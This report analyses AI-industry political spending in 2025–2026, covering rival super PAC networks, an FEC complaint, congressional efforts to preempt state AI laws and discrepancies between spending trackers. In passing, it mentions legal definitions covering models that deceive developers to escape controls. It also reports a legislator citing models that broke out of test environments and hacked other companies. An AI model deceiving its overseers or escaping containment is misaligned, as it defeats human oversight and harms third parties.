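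According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), the super PAC Think Big had spent $6.7 million, with 96.8% going to Lantern Production Consultants. Another super PAC, American Mission, had spent $4.4 million, with about 94% going to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. The super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of services, including television ads, text messages, consulting and payment fees. The Campaign Legal Center found only one other client, a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funds.

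A political committee must report whom it pays, but it usually doesn't have to list the subcontractors its suppliers hire. The FEC allowed this omission in a 1983 opinion about a supplier that was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract independently and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions and exist to hide who does the work.

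The FEC has acted against such arrangements before. Louis Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm to keep voters from learning of the company's connection to the white supremacist David Duke. By contrast, the evidence against Think Big and American Mission is circumstantial, and the complaint does not identify who owns the two companies or whom they paid. In a 2022 case, three commissioners also interpreted the law more narrowly, as requiring a committee to name subcontractors only if the supplier is merely a conduit for payments. The Campaign Legal Center considers that interpretation mistaken and was challenging the dismissal of the case in court.

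Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported the allegations the next day, but the FEC could not act on them because four commissioners must approve enforcement and it had only two. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the FEC still had two commissioners on 2 December and a backlog of more than 300 cases. No comparable complaint against the Public First network appears to have made the news.

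The Senate was expected to vote on 7 December on two Republican nominees whose confirmation would give the FEC enough members to resume enforcement (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). One of them, Andrew Woodson, has the same name as a lawyer who worked on Crossroads' briefs in the CREW case. Even with a full commission, a decision could take years. According to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*, it was plausible that the FEC would not rule on disputes from this period until 2029 or later.

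## The fight over overriding state AI laws

Public First Action and Leading the Future disagreed most about whether Congress should override state AI laws, and what federal rules should replace them. Congress and the White House tried several times to override state laws between May 2025 and December 2026, but no such bill became law. The first proposal would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, while the three main bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

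### The state laws at issue

States regulate many uses of AI. California alone enacted 42 AI laws between 2015 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Laws aimed at frontier developers are newer and much less common. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of state frontier laws, includes only California, New York and Illinois.

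California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 also protects employees who report such dangers.

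New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Alex Bores helped write. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
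|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million a year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

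Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. The developer decides how much risk to accept, and neither law lets a state official stop the release of a model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, five months before its first donation to Public First Action.

### Whether one national rule would be better

Supporters of preemption say AI companies sell the same product everywhere and should not have to comply with fifty different sets of state laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Washington Examiner that states were producing thousands of "costly, confusing, contradictory" mandates.

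The frontier laws give this complaint little support so far. California and New York use the same thresholds, and a company can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The complaint is stronger against broader laws. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, listed Colorado's 2024 AI Act first among the state laws it wanted reviewed. That act regulates AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. If many states wrote their own versions, an employer could face different rules in each state for the same software.

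Supporters also worry that small firms cannot afford large compliance departments. This concern applies more to laws like Colorado's, which cover many more businesses, than to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The main duties in those two laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a start-up that trains only smaller models has no duties as a developer under either.

Thierer also argued that state rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China. SB 53 probably slows the largest developers very little, because writing a safety framework takes little effort compared with training a frontier model, and they published such documents before any state required them. A law requiring state approval before each release could slow them much more.

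A better argument for federal control may be that one large state can end up setting policy for everyone. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Voters elsewhere have no say in those choices. The federal government also has intelligence and weapons expertise that states lack. These are good reasons for Congress to pass a law, but they do not justify blocking state laws before it does.

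The main reason to keep the state laws is that no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that a moratorium would create a "regulatory vacuum". Carson already ran that advocacy group when he launched Public First. Evans's letter replied to this kind of concern by noting that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. But laws against fraud or negligence mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and they do not require developers to disclose dangers they find in their own models.

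States can also try out rules that Congress might later adopt. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, saw signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cited state bills as an example. But Congress can learn from comparing state rules only if they differ, and those differences burden companies.

State laws also affect bargaining over federal legislation. A company that faces several state laws has a reason to accept a federal one, but it would lose much of that reason if Congress blocked the state laws first.

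A federal AI law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar states from going further. Leading the Future wanted a law that barred them, and OpenAI lobbied on the same side before it changed its position. Public First Action and Anthropic would accept such a law only in exchange for stronger federal safeguards.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first proposal on 13 May 2025, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, according to the text quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The ban also covered state laws on AI systems and automated decision systems. The section included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

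The House passed the bill on 22 May on a party-line vote. The AI section was only about 450 words long, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it was there and would have voted no if she had, PolitiFact reported.

Senate Republicans were using a budget process that needs only a simple majority, but its "Byrd rule" excludes provisions that do not affect spending or revenue. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium to get around that rule. Under the new text, a state had to comply with the moratorium to receive money from a federal programme that expands broadband access.

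Opponents and supporters then disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that, by the time of the vote, the measure would have restricted access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. But the Center for American Progress (2025) argued that the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk. If so, many states would have had little real choice.

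Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee co-sponsored a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years. She then abandoned it, saying it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later, Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reported.

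Senators were less united than the 99-1 vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed, and his colleagues had little reason to defend a provision that was about to fail. Still, the opposition was broad, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied against the moratorium, PBS reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

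Neither network existed at the time of the vote. Leading the Future launched eight weeks later. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium in June, but Anthropic made its first gift more than seven months after the vote, so the gift cannot have affected the result. Public First Action's February ads praising Blackburn may have been partly a reward for her role in the vote.

### The defence bill and the executive order

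Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, circulating language that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. Leaders often attach measures to this bill that would struggle to pass alone.

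The attempt failed, and Congress passed the bill without the override. The bill's AI provisions included some on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The override never received a separate floor vote, so the record does not show which members would have supported it.

The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order. A version leaked on 20 November, and the administration apparently paused the order while Congress considered overriding state AI laws through legislation, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Carson and Stewart announced Public First during this pause. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

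The order told federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of burdensome state laws by March 2026. Rules on bias testing, impact assessments and transparency were likely targets, according to the law firm ZwillGen.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.
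- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress that overrode conflicting state laws.

The order exempted child safety laws from the preemption effort. This removed the objection that Blackburn had raised in July, at least in part.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order depended on federal agencies setting standards that would displace state rules. In *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Skadden questioned whether Congress had given the agencies that authority. The order did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

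Congress had twice failed to pass a law overriding state AI laws before Anthropic donated to Public First Action. The second attempt failed even though Leading the Future was already operating.

### Trading state laws for federal safeguards

In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations asking Congress to override state AI laws that it considered unduly burdensome. Its approach changed the next month, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described a "remarkable shift" in what officials said and did after Mythos. He wrote that the administration had previously dismissed national security concerns about AI and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

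On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed compromise proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, federal law would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks.

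Much of this was already state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three states' frontier laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions were stricter than the states' in some places and weaker in others. Under the draft, a company would have to report a critical safety incident even if nobody had been harmed. But unlike the state laws, the draft did not count cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls as critical safety incidents.

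Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption. He said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", according to a report on ArcaMax. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

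Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. They released it on 21 July and formally introduced it two days later with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three levels of duty:

- All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
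- Those with revenue above $50 million that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

The spending test would cover a heavily funded developer with few sales, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold could miss. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall below the computing threshold and outside both the states' rules and the federal bill. The summary mentions a power for regulators to raise that threshold but not one to lower it.

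The bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. Neither California nor New York has a comparable power.

In exchange, states could not have imposed "new substantive obligations" concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They would have kept their laws on child safety and on how people use AI. It is unclear whether the existing frontier laws would have survived. The word "new" suggests they would have, and Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supported the bill, said it would take precedence over new state laws. But the summary also lists SB 53, the RAISE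 Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted.

The July bill came much closer than the June draft to meeting Anthropic's condition for preemption. Anthropic announced its second gift on the day the sponsors released the bill. Like the bill, Anthropic's July proposals included independent evaluation, civil penalties and a power to block a model. The timing and the shared measures do not show that Anthropic influenced the text, because the sponsors had published their first draft seven weeks earlier and other groups wanted the same measures.

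According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, narrowing the preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft. Carson's allies were less satisfied, and Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The House did not vote on the bill that summer. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committees but none had reached the floor. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed the act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee that month.

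### The three bills of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

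| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Who would check models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
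| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could effectively prohibit fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem.

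Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it would let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Maloy's support suggests that a federal minimum can appeal to Republicans who want to protect states' powers, though she is only one member.

Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, but Trahan said the two were still talking. The July bill had support from both parties, but without him the revised one does not. Without some preemption of state laws, Republicans who wanted a single standard have less reason to vote for new duties on developers.

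Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of all three proposals would probably have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto a bill, and most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

### What the legislative record can show about the gift

Congress moved towards Public First Action's position after Anthropic's gift. In June a leading House Democrat was still willing to freeze state AI laws for three years. By December none of the main proposals would override a stronger state law. But several other events in the same months probably mattered more than the gift.

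Anthropic's release of Mythos appears to have influenced the White House more than its donation did. Officials changed their approach soon after the company announced Mythos, and Bullock attributes the shift to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. By August the administration had completed a framework for frontier models that it called voluntary, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that developers could not refuse it in practice. A government that already supervises models has less reason to fight state disclosure laws.

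Later incidents increased the pressure, and Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by citing models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The Democrats then won the midterms, which weakened the Republicans who had led the early attempts at preemption.

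The clearest change in a bill's text was the narrowing of the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state laws. Trahan's office said that she and Obernolte made the change after feedback from critics of the June draft, including Public Knowledge. Public First Action may have lobbied for the same change, but the office's account does not mention the group.

Votes would be better evidence. A researcher could test whether members whom the Public First network supported were more likely to oppose preemption than similar members it did not support. Congress does not appear to have held a floor vote on preemption since the gift, so that comparison is not yet possible. Groups name the bills they worked on in lobbying reports, but they need not disclose what they asked for or whether a legislator agreed.

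Congress's failure to pass a preemption law is weak evidence that the gift had influence. Opponents of a bill can usually stop it more easily than supporters can pass it, and preemption had already failed twice without Anthropic's money. The evidence would be stronger if Congress came close to passing a law barring stricter state rules and members whom Public First Action had lobbied changed sides, or if a final law contained language the group had drafted.

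## What the spending reports show

Federal filings show more about the election campaigns than about Anthropic's gift. Leading the Future's super PACs spent about $37.6 million supporting and opposing candidates for Congress, and Public First's spent about $26 million. The filings identify almost all of Leading the Future's large donors, but Public First's biggest super PAC got most of its money from the nonprofit Public First Action, so the original donors are mostly unknown.

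### What the committees report

A super PAC has to report its larger election ads almost as soon as it pays for them. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 24 April, lists $18,000 to produce an ad supporting Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio, and $57,720 to run it online. The money went to a firm in Santa Barbara. The form shows the payee, date, amount, purpose and candidate, but not whose donations paid for the ad.

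Donors' names appear in separate reports that come out less often, so published spending totals are more up to date than donor totals. Committees had until 3 December to file a post-election report covering 15 October to 23 November. On 1 December, the fundraising figures for Jobs and Democracy in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still ended at 30 September.

Most of the totals in the press come from two trackers. Transformer collects filings from selected committees with known ties to the AI industry and updates its figures every six hours, according to its *About This Tracker* page. The researcher Molly White runs the other, Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. On the site, she warns readers not to add donations, cash in hand and spending together, because they are the same money at three stages. Some of the site's headline figures also combine AI with cryptocurrency.

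### Leading the Future's money

Four people gave about $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The next largest donor shown, Ron Conway, gave $500,000.

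Large donations to the main super PAC then stopped for a while. It had $51.1 million at the end of March, according to Transformer. Axios reported that it sent $20 million to its two partisan arms over the next three months and still had $31.5 million at the end of June. New donations therefore could have done little more than cover its running costs. Brockman had planned another donation but cancelled it.

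The network announced much larger figures than it disclosed in its filings. NOTUS (2026) reported that in January the network claimed it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. The FEC filings for the same period showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million left, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April, the network had announced a total above $140 million, while its main super PAC had reported raising about $75.5 million.

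Some of the difference is probably money held by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. The announced totals may also include pledges, but the network has not published a breakdown.

The main super PAC mostly passes money to other committees. Think Big spent $18.7 million on independent expenditures and American Mission spent $16.3 million. Building the Future, a committee set up late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres, spent another $2.5 million. Transformer found that it had reported no donations by 30 September, and it began advertising in mid-October. A super PAC that raises its money that late does not have to name the donors until after the election.

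Half of the network's spending on candidates, $18.8 million, supported Republicans. Another $10.6 million supported Democrats, and the remaining $8.2 million opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores. More than $30 million had gone through newly created Delaware companies by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint concerns this practice.

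### The Public First network's money

Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic arm, had raised $20.7 million by 30 September. Public First Action gave about $15.4 million of that directly, or 74%, according to Transformer. Another $4.05 million came from Public First PAC, which had raised much of its money from Anthropic's executives and staff. Individuals gave little directly, and the largest such donation listed was $100,000 from Jan Leike.

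Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.5 million on candidates by 1 December. Defending Our Values, the Republican arm, had spent $7.4 million by 22 October, according to Citation Needed. The two figures add up to $25.9 million, more than half of it for Bores. The total may be a little higher, because the Republican arm's figure stops before the election.

Public First's super PACs spent about $1.4 million opposing candidates, all of them Republicans, compared with $8.2 million by Leading the Future.

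Citation Needed's fundraising figures for the network are much too low. Its October page shows the three super PACs raising $12.9 million and spending $23.3 million, which would have required large debts. It lists only $2.9 million in receipts for Jobs and Democracy, so it seems to omit most of the transfers from the nonprofit. As a result, the site's fundraising totals make it look as if Leading the Future had six times as much money as the network.

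### Why the published totals differ

The estimates of AI spending in the table below range from $23.3 million to $79 million, partly because some cover one network and others the whole field. The lowest is Citation Needed's October figure for the Public First network. A week later, Sledge (2026) analysed FEC records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and put the same network's spending at about $24.4 million. The highest estimate, from Tech Influence Watch, appeared in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) took totals for each side from Transformer's tracker three days after the vote. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, covers more organisations than either tracker's account of the two networks.

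| Source | Date in 2026 | What is counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | 12 June | Spending by 17 groups, from FEC, tax and other public records | More than $54 million |
| Citation Needed | 22 October | Public First super PACs, independent expenditures in 14 races | $23.3 million |
| Sledge | Late October | Public First network, spending on federal candidates | About $24.4 million |
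| Stan, from Tech Influence Watch | 5 November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests | $79 million |
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | 6 November | Independent expenditures by super PACs on the safety side | $44.4 million |
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | 6 November | Independent expenditures by super PACs on the industry side | $27.9 million |
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | 6 November | Both sides together | $72.3 million |
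| Citation Needed | Early December | Leading the Future super PACs, independent expenditures in 50 races | $37.6 million |
| Public First's own account | After June | Apparently all spending by the nonprofit and its super PACs | More than $63 million |

Transformer's safety total is much higher than Sledge's figure for Public First because it covers more groups. Its "pro-safety" category also includes Guardrails Alliance, which is funded by AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic operatives. Gage calls these two groups "AI Populists" because they object mainly to the industry's power. The Public First network also had allies, such as a group backed by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. All of these other groups account for roughly $18 million of the $44.4 million.

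The date of each figure matters most around the Manhattan primary in June. Citation Needed's *Networks* listed $10.9 million for Public First that month. NPR reported that OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money, put the total at $16.6 million by 22 June. By July, Citation Needed's total was $20.8 million.

Some of the trackers' totals differ even when the dates and groups match. Transformer shows $15 million from Jobs and Democracy in support of Bores, while Citation Needed's page from October, four months after the primary, shows $13.2 million. Sledge's figures are close to Citation Needed's. Transformer and Citation Needed may treat amended or duplicate filings differently, but neither has explained the gap.

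Transformer's figure of $27.9 million for the industry side seems too low. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries. Even if all of Public First's $24.4 million went to primaries, Leading the Future must have spent at least $26.3 million on them. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan. Its total would therefore be more than $36 million, close to Citation Needed's figure of $37.6 million. Transformer's tracker may not yet have processed some late filings.

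Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future and Transformer's safety total add up to $82 million, close to Tech Influence Watch's $79 million. The two trackers' figures therefore seem to match fairly well for the safety side and differ mainly for the industry.

Federal totals for independent expenditures also leave out spending on state elections. Chenoweth (2026) reported in August, in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, that super PACs on both sides were putting money into state contests. Leading the Future's main super PAC sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida in early 2026, according to Axios.

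Independent expenditures also exclude staff, offices, polling and most issue advertising. Jobs and Democracy had paid out $20.1 million by the end of September, at least $1.6 million more than it had spent on candidates even by December. The gap is larger for Leading the Future. If its super PACs raised $80.8 million, spent $37.6 million on candidates and had just over $20 million left, about $23 million went to other things, including the Florida committee.

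Issue advertising and overheads probably also explain most of the difference of about $37 million between Public First's own figure of $63 million and the $26 million in the trackers. A nonprofit with a large education and lobbying programme could easily have spent that much. The difference is close to the $40 million that Anthropic gave, but this may be a coincidence. Public First has not published accounts showing what the $63 million paid for.

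### Whether safety groups were outmatched

In July, Axios described groups focused on AI safety as "far behind" the industry in fundraising. That was reasonable based on the super PACs' filings, but those filings don't include the money Public First Action keeps in its own accounts. In April, Leading the Future's main super PAC reported $51 million in cash to the FEC. That same month, Brad Carson told Axios that Public First Action had more than $50 million, but that balance did not appear in an FEC report.

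| Measure | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising by its own account | More than $140 million by April | More than $80 million by 30 June, before Anthropic's second $20 million |
| Cash in spring 2026 | About $51 million in the main super PAC | More than $50 million in the nonprofit, according to Carson |
| Spent on federal candidates | $37.6 million | About $26 million |
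| Spent against candidates | $8.2 million | About $1.4 million |
| Cash at the last report | Just over $20 million at the end of the campaign | $670,390 in Jobs and Democracy on 30 September; nonprofit's balance not public |

Leading the Future's network had more money than Public First's, but the gap was smaller than it appears in the filings. Anthropic's second gift would have taken Public First's announced fundraising past $100 million, compared with $140 million for Leading the Future. Both figures are self-reported. Public First also had less freedom to spend its money on elections because of Anthropic's restriction and the tax limits on its nonprofit.

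Leading the Future also ended up spending more on candidates than Public First did. According to Citation Needed, it was ahead by $18.1 million to $10.9 million in June and by $24.7 million to $20.8 million in July.

The result changes when the safety side includes the other groups. In early April, Transformer's tracker had the industry ahead, $8.15 million to $3.56 million. By October, the headline of Curi (2026), *AI safety money floods into political races*, described the opposite trend. Transformer's November totals put the safety side ahead by $16.5 million. Using Citation Needed's more plausible figure for Leading the Future reduces the lead to about $7 million. The lead would shrink slightly more if the industry side included Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates.

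Safety groups therefore probably outspent the industry on candidates, but by less than Transformer's totals imply. They needed help from organisations whose donors and aims differed from Public First's. A donor to Guardrails Alliance who mainly wanted to weaken AI companies' political power might not have supported Anthropic's policies.

Both sides spent little by the standards of the midterms. Outside groups spent $3.2 billion in the general election contests that had been called by mid-November and $777.4 million in primaries, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). The $79 million from AI super PACs is about 2% of the combined total, but the two networks supplied about 6.5% of all outside money in primaries. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, paid out $471 million in 2026, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

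### Money left unspent

Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny. Most of its spending went to safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. After the election, Leading the Future gave a different explanation, calling its work "a multi-cycle effort" and pointing to 2028, according to Gage. The money could also serve as a threat to legislators, as Fairshake's fund did. The bank balance in the filings would be the same under all three explanations, so evidence for the threat would have to come from legislators or their staff.

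Public First may have ended with even more unspent money. If it raised more than $100 million and spent about $63 million, it had roughly $37 million left at the time of that estimate. Some of that may have come from Anthropic's donation, which the group could not spend on election ads.

### The donors and payments that stay hidden

Anthropic's $40 million is more than the total Public First's super PACs spent on candidates, but the super PACs' filings do not include a company's gift to a nonprofit for public education. The filings show that Public First Action transferred $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, but not which of the nonprofit's donors supplied the money.

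The nonprofit's annual tax return should eventually show its total income and its spending by broad category. That could show whether it spent at least $40 million on education and other non-electoral work, which is a minimum test of whether it followed Anthropic's restriction. The nonprofit could pass that test and still have used some of Anthropic's money for elections.

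## How far this was Anthropic against OpenAI

Reporters usually described the two networks as stand-ins for Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies disagreed about state AI laws at the start of 2026, and OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But OpenAI says it gave the network no money, some of its employees helped fund the other side's campaigns, and by June OpenAI's policy positions were close to Anthropic's.

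### Why it looked like a fight between companies

The New York Times wrote that Anthropic's February gift "effectively kicks off a new conflict between the rivals", as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Dueling Super PACs* (2026). On the same day, Semafor called OpenAI a "top political spender". By June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* was describing a "proxy war". In that report, the researcher Molly White said the political antagonism mirrored the competition between the two companies.

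The companies' rivalry predates the networks. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they thought it had become reckless under its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The companies now compete for staff, customers and investors. Shortly before the February gift, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial promoting its chatbot as ad-free. Days later, OpenAI started showing ads to some ChatGPT users.

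The two companies had also taken different sides on state laws. OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill by Scott Wiener to regulate AI developers, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

The best evidence for the usual description is the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane had helped launch Fairshake, and he held talks with Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, before Leading the Future began. He was among those who advised on setting up the super PACs and the nonprofit Build American AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy also believe he chose Josh Vlasto as the network's co-leader. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

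OpenAI's spokesperson said that Lehane was consulted in 2025 but had no current involvement. Even by that account, the executive in charge of OpenAI's lobbying helped create the network. That connects the company to Leading the Future more directly than a private donation by its president does.

### Who paid for Leading the Future

Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million was about 31% of what the network's super PACs raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave twice as much, about 62%. Their firm has invested in OpenAI, so their money could be counted as OpenAI's too. In *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, Gold grouped Brockman with "several of OpenAI's top investors" when describing the network's donors.

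But OpenAI and its investors can want different laws. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both of which OpenAI came to support.

On the day of Anthropic's gift, Lehane told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company itself would not make similar donations. He told Gold that OpenAI was not giving to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

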